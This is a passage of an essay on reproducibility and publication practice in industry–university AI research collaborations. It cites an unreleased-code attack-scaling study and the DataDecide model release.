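Souly and colleagues published an unwelcome finding, since it suggests that attacks of this kind do not get harder as models grow. Its publication is mildly reassuring about this collaboration but is little evidence about others, because outsiders cannot count the results that partners decided not to release.

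Outsiders may also be unable to check published results. Souly and colleagues reasonably withheld code and data that might help an attacker, but few universities could repeat the largest runs even with full instructions. The experiments on Pythia are easier to reproduce and support the same conclusion, so readers do not have to rely entirely on the runs done with a company's resources.

Where security is not a concern, a partner can make a project much more useful by releasing the models. The Allen Institute for AI did this for *DataDecide*, which it produced with researchers at two American universities. Retraining the 1-billion-parameter models alone would take about 1,300 H100-days. Before work begins, a university group could ask a company to release the models and to grant a written right to publish whatever the result. Other researchers could then test both arms themselves, including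 for behaviours the original team had not thought to measure.
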